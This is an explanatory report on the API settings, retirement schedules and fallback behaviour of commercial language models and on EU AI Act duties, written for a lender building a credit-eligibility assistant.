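New features also need checking. OpenAI's asynchronous tool calls let GPT-6 answer independent parts of a request while a tool is still running. The lender should leave this feature off for policy searches because the model might misjudge which parts depend on the policy.

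Contract terms can rule out a model before any testing. Anthropic's API rejects Claude Fable 5.1 requests from organisations that haven't allowed 30-day data retention, which is a problem for a lender that has promised its customers zero retention.

### How long an older model lasts

Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each model. For its current models, that date is a year after release. The table gives the dates listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of 3 December 2026 for some models that still accept one or both controls.

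| Model | Controls it accepts | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning off, forced calls | 22 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning off, forced calls | Not before 28 May 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Forced calls | Not before 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning off, forced calls | Not before 24 July 2027 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reasoning off, forced calls | Not before 7 October 2027 |

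A model may stay active past its earliest retirement date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has since 15 October 2026. But Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice, so it could announce the retirement of Opus 5 as early as 25 May 2027. If the lender needs four months to test and approve a replacement, it would have to start in March to be safe, because requests to a retired model fail.

Developers who follow Anthropic's advice on replacement models can lose these controls. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 to users of Opus 4.5, and it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 to users of Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November. Neither replacement accepts forced tool calls.

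A developer can also lose settings on a model that hasn't been retired. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the sampling settings from every model. Earlier API versions still accept them on older models, so a developer who stays on an old model for its settings should also pin an earlier API version.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down most generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol, which can't run with reasoning off. For GPT-5.1, which shuts down on 1 April 2027, OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Sol, which still lets developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's list of models includes a `shutdown_date` field, so a program can check it daily and warn the developer.

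These dates apply to the providers' own services. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of its cloud service that it manages. An intermediary may also drop a model early. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot, its coding assistant, would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on 1 September, five months before the earliest date Anthropic might retire it.

Google's shutdown dates have confused at least one customer. The forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* points out that Google listed no date for the model on one platform and 20 October 2026 on another.

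### When the settings change without the developer noticing

Fixing an application after a model upgrade can mean turning off its reasoning. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.6 chat completion reasoning effort [bug / behavior change]*, a developer who had upgraded from GPT-5.4 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found that requests to Chat Completions now failed. GPT-5.6, like GPT-6 Sol and Luna, allows tools there only with reasoning off. The developer could either move to Responses or turn reasoning off by setting the effort to `none`.

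Another user replied that the restriction started with GPT-5.4. *BUG REPORT*, a thread about the agent framework crewAI, describes the same error on all three GPT-5.6 models whenever an agent has tools.

Setting the effort to `none` is the quicker fix, and a framework can apply it for the developer. For Drupal, a system for building websites, marcus_johansson proposed always setting the effort to `none` when GPT-5.4 uses tools. Anyone who installed such an update would see the error disappear, but might not notice that the model had also stopped reasoning whenever it had tools. For the lender, that would include every eligibility question.

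OpenAI's documentation made the problem harder to diagnose. *Migrate to the Responses API* has said that tool calls are not allowed when reasoning is set to `none`. The error message and users' reports describe the opposite restriction, so this is probably a mistake. A reply in the forum thread *Chat Completions overbilling or injecting on empty tools list API parameter* acknowledged that the documentation did not clearly mention the limitation.

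A successful test doesn't rule out the error. APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to models, found on 2 September that setting the effort to `low`, `medium`, `high` or `xhigh` triggered it, while omitting the effort setting did not. It warned that the result also depended on the upstream route a request took, so the same model could accept a request once and reject it later.

Automatic fallbacks can change the settings as well as the model. Suppose the lender uses Fable 5.1 and has opted in to having Opus 4.8 answer any request that a safety filter declines. Fable 5.1 doesn't need a reasoning setting, but if the lender leaves it out, Opus 4.8 will probably answer the declined request without reasoning. The lender can prevent this by specifying the reasoning setting for the fallback model.

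In a similar case that Anthropic documents, the API itself switches reasoning off when a request with `between_tools` falls back from Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5.

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an earlier Opus model answers requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. The lender should confirm whether this fallback still requires opting in on the API.

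Model names can be ambiguous too. OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models, so a developer who wants a cheaper one has to use its full name.

The log described earlier should reveal most of these changes. The lender could also send a difficult eligibility question through the whole system every day. If the model uses no reasoning tokens for several days, something between the program and the model has probably changed the settings.

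### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's term "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A lender that builds an assistant on Claude is therefore probably the provider of that assistant. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. Anthropic is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

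Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those intended to assess people's creditworthiness, other than to detect fraud. An assistant that only explains the published loan rules probably falls outside that category. One that uses a customer's income to indicate whether they qualify comes much closer to it, and the lender should get legal advice before launching it.

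If the assistant is high-risk, these five articles matter most:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Log each policy lookup, reply and staff intervention |
| 13 | Provider of the system | Output that deployers can interpret, with instructions on capabilities, limits, oversight and logs | Show staff the rule behind each answer and document known errors |
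| 14 | Provider of the system | A design that lets people understand its limits, override its output and stop it | Let staff correct an answer, take over a chat or shut the assistant down |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring and retention of logs | Train the staff in charge, review errors and keep the logs |
| 53 | Provider of the general-purpose model | Documentation that helps developers understand the model and meet their own duties | Obtain Anthropic's documentation and keep it with the test results |

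These articles require results, such as a traceable record and effective human oversight, and let the developer choose the method. They don't require a reasoning switch or a forced tool call. The lender can produce the record by fetching the policy in its own code and logging the lookup. Article 14's requirement that people be able to stop the system applies to the assistant as a whole, so the lender can meet it without being able to stop the model's reasoning.

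Article 13 is more open to dispute. It doesn't mention a model's raw reasoning, and showing staff the rule and the customer's details may be enough for them to interpret an eligibility answer. A critic could still argue that staff can't properly interpret an answer if the reasoning behind it is hidden. Consumer credit and data protection law may require more than Article 13 does, so the lender has to check those separately.

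Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

Article 53 gives developers a right to information about a model, but not to any particular setting. If Anthropic documents that a model rejects forced tool calls, the article doesn't oblige it to restore support for them. Companies have had to provide this information since 2 August 2025, but for models they released before then, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

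An EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as credit assessment, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and replacing a retired model might count as such a change. Anthropic could have retired every Claude model it now offers by then, since none has an earliest possible retirement date after 9 November 2027. The lender should therefore plan to meet these duties with its own code and records, whichever settings its current model accepts.
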